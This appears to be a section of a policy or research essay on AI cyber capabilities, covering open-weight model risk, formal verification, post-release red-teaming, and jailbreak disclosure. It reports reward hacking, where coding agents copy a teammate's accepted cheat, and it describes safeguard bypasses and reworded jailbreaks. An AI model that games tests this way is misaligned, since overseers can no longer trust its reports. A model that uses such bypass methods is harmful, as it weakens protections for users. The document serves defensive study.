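*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Firefox received 423 fixes in April, after Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

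Finding flaws uses only part of the head start. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks, during which selected security partners could test it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the weights appeared on 28 August, defenders with Mythos Preview had 143 days. Suppose a flaw took 71 days to fix, as PHP's did, and another 43 to install everywhere, the typical time in Verizon's report. That leaves

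143 − 71 − 43 = 29 days

to find it, or until 6 May. Calif reported its PHP attack on 11 August, and the fix came out nearly eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights. The PHP Foundation had even scanned the code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, so access to a strong model did not ensure that defenders found the attack in time.

The 143 days may be too short, because GLM-5.3 scores below Mythos Preview's 165 on Epoch AI's index. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, still judge that models with similar abilities have arrived. They bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. In *a year to fix security*, jyn agrees with their warning but notes that Anthropic has a financial reason to discourage the use of open models.

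Defenders' head start can also help attackers, as it did with Firefox. Mozilla's engineers had used Mythos Preview for months when GLM-5.3 defeated six versions in a row by reading newly published fixes. Each flaw that defenders repair in public gives attackers another fix to copy from. There were also more flaws left to find. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model had found another 81 by November.

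#### Who gets the head start

Restricted access leaves some defenders out. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues open-source developers and small security teams also need these tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable models, whereas Z.ai's limits were temporary. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it compared.

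Some commentators doubt that the head start matters as much as its supporters believe. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restrictions could no longer keep these abilities from attackers. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an argument from a few weeks earlier, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a little over a month and Lambert saw few signs of new harm. The rush of serious disclosures in October, including PHP's, came afterwards. Lambert still largely stands by the argument, though nervously, and points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit a web page. But a month or two is a short time to judge by, because investigators can be slow to discover break-ins.

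### Proofs that rule out a class of flaw

Faster patching helps with one flaw at a time. A mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, which leaves attackers none of that kind to find or copy. Until recently, such proofs took years of expert work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so it catches mistakes by the model that an ordinary code review might miss. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

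Each proof covers only the property it states. For a library used with RISC-V chips, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or mistakes that involve no memory error. Nomad's contract, for example, was running exactly as written when it paid out to thieves. Developers also have to redo or adapt a proof when they change the code it covers.

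The 123 proofs are evidence that AI can do this work on real software. It is unknown whether they will reduce the number of attacks, because attackers can turn to code that nobody has proved. The greatest benefit may come from proving libraries that many programs include, where fixing one flaw would otherwise take thousands of separate updates.

### Repeating red-team tests after release

Red-teamers usually test an AI model before its release, but people keep attacking it for as long as it is in use. In the 2023 jailbreak data, a filter that nobody updated missed far more jailbreaks after nine months than at first. This is evidence for retesting after release, but it doesn't establish how often to retest.

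A rough calculation can help a developer choose a testing schedule. If a new jailbreak appears at a random time and the next test catches it, it goes undetected for about 15 days on average with monthly tests and three and a half days with weekly tests. Other users can copy a jailbreak within minutes, so they can use it for nearly all of that time. A developer could also run an extra test whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out, because attackers will use that model to search for jailbreaks. Both schedules are proposals, and nobody appears to have compared them in practice.

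#### Testing variants of a closed exploit

The evidence most strongly supports testing variants of an exploit after it has been patched. KataGo's training stopped the original cyclic attack but not newly trained versions of it, and rewording a blocked jailbreak could make it work again. A red team that only replayed the original attacks would have reported both exploits as fixed.

After each fix, the team could instead give an attacker a fixed budget against the repaired system and record how much of it the next successful attack uses. For KataGo, the amount of computing each new attack needed is a better measure of the defence than a pass or fail result. Such a test can be cheap for jailbreaks. One automated search used a few hundred dollars of queries, though developing the search program took months. If the search fails within the budget, it shows only that finding the next variant would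 take more than the team spent.

#### Testing agents together

A coding agent that behaves well alone may cheat after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Controlled experiments support this for several models. A realistic test would therefore put a cheat marked as accepted in the shared record and count how many agents copy it. It should allow several attempts at each problem, since GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied a cheat until it had failed once. It should also include cheats that other agents have rewritten, because some models copied these far more often than the originals.

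The propagation factor offers a possible standard for passing. If agents see five earlier programs and solve 40% of the problems honestly, a small share of cheats dies out only if an agent that sees one cheat copies it less than

0.4 / 5 = 8%

of the time. To be 95% confident of that, a tester who saw no copying at all would need 36 independent trials, since 0.92³⁶ is just under 0.05. Any copying would mean running more. This standard is a proposal, and it would need separate measurements for each model, set of instructions and type of problem. It also does not apply where honest agents can never pass, as in Vaid's experiments.

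### How much of a finding to publish

Software researchers usually publish details after a fix is available. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months, until most users have installed the fix. It released some of its Mythos reports early because it thought other projects urgently needed to learn from them, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

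When the developer of a hosted model updates its filter to block a jailbreak, every user gets the change at once, without having to install anything, so a researcher could publish the jailbreak soon afterwards. Publishing before the update gives everyone a working exploit, as happened in software with Copy Fail, which was copied hundreds of times. Davies and colleagues withheld some details of their automated search even after telling the developers, because a search method can produce new jailbreaks after a filter blocks the old ones.

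Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are harder to handle because the finder would have to tell every company and wait for the slowest to fix it, and each additional company makes a leak more likely. For an open-weight model, waiting may achieve little, because people can keep using the vulnerable copy forever. A researcher could publish how often the attack succeeded and what kind of request it used, and send the exact prompt only to developers. Outsiders could then judge the risk, though they could not check the result.

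Withholding a jailbreak prompt from a public report may protect less than it used to. AI agents have found a software exploit from only a rough hint, but nobody seems to have tested whether they can recreate a jailbreak the same way. A red team could test this by giving an attacking model only the planned public summary and recording how long it takes to recreate the attack. If the model succeeds within hours, withholding the prompt gives developers only those hours to respond.

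Keeping an exploit secret can also delay a fix. A filter can learn from one example, but only if its developer receives it, and a developer with no deadline may not act on it. The researcher who reported ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July 2026 claimed that one still worked in December. A fixed disclosure deadline, like Project Zero's 90 days for software, would press AI companies to respond. The deadline could be much shorter for a hosted filter, but nobody has yet measured how long companies need to fix a reported exploit.

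Descriptions of reward hacks raise another problem because future models may train on them. In Hu and colleagues' study, training on such descriptions had little effect alone but prepared models to learn the hacks during reinforcement learning. Publishing a hack therefore seems safest after developers have fixed the test it exploits, so that a model that remembers the hack gets no reward for trying it.
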